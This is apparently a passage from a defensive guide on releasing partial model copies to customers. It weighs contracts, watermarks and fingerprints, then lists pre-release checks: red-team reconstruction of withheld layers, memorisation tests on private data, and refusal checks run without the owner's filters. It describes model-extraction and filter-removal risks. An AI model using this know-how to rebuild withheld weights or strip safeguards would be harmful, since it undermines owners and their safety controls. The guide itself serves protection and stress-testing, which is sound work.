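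A contract can forbid the customer from training the emulator, sharing it, or using it after the project ends. This makes most sense with a few known customers who have something to lose, such as hospitals. A contract can't undo a leak, and the owner may never find out about one. Li and colleagues make the same objection to watermarks, which can prove ownership but don't stop anyone from using a stolen model unnoticed. Contracts work better when combined with fingerprints, because a contract is hard to enforce without evidence of where the leaked copy came from.

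### Before releasing a copy

1. Decide whether it would be acceptable for the copy to become public. If not, use secure hardware or keep the model.
2. Count the original weights in the copy, including the adapter and embeddings. Add those in every copy already released, and use the same list of layers each time.
3. Assume that the customer knows the architecture and the full depth.
4. Train every weight in the copy, not just the adapter, with the data and computing power that a determined customer might have. Compare the result with the full model and with the best free model of similar size. If the free model is just as good, the copy gives away little capability.
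5. Have someone who can't see the missing layers try to rebuild them, first from the copy and public text and then with queries to the tuned model. Failure is evidence only against attacks of that kind and size.
6. Test the copy on known passages from the training data, especially private ones, both before and after further training. Check perplexity as well as whether it reproduces the text.
7. Repeat the refusal check on the copy, since the customer can run it without the owner's filters.
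8. Keep an exact record of what each customer received, and confirm that the fingerprint survives the cut, the repair and some fine-tuning.
9. Limit what the tuned model's service returns. Customers who need only answers shouldn't receive full scores or internal vectors.
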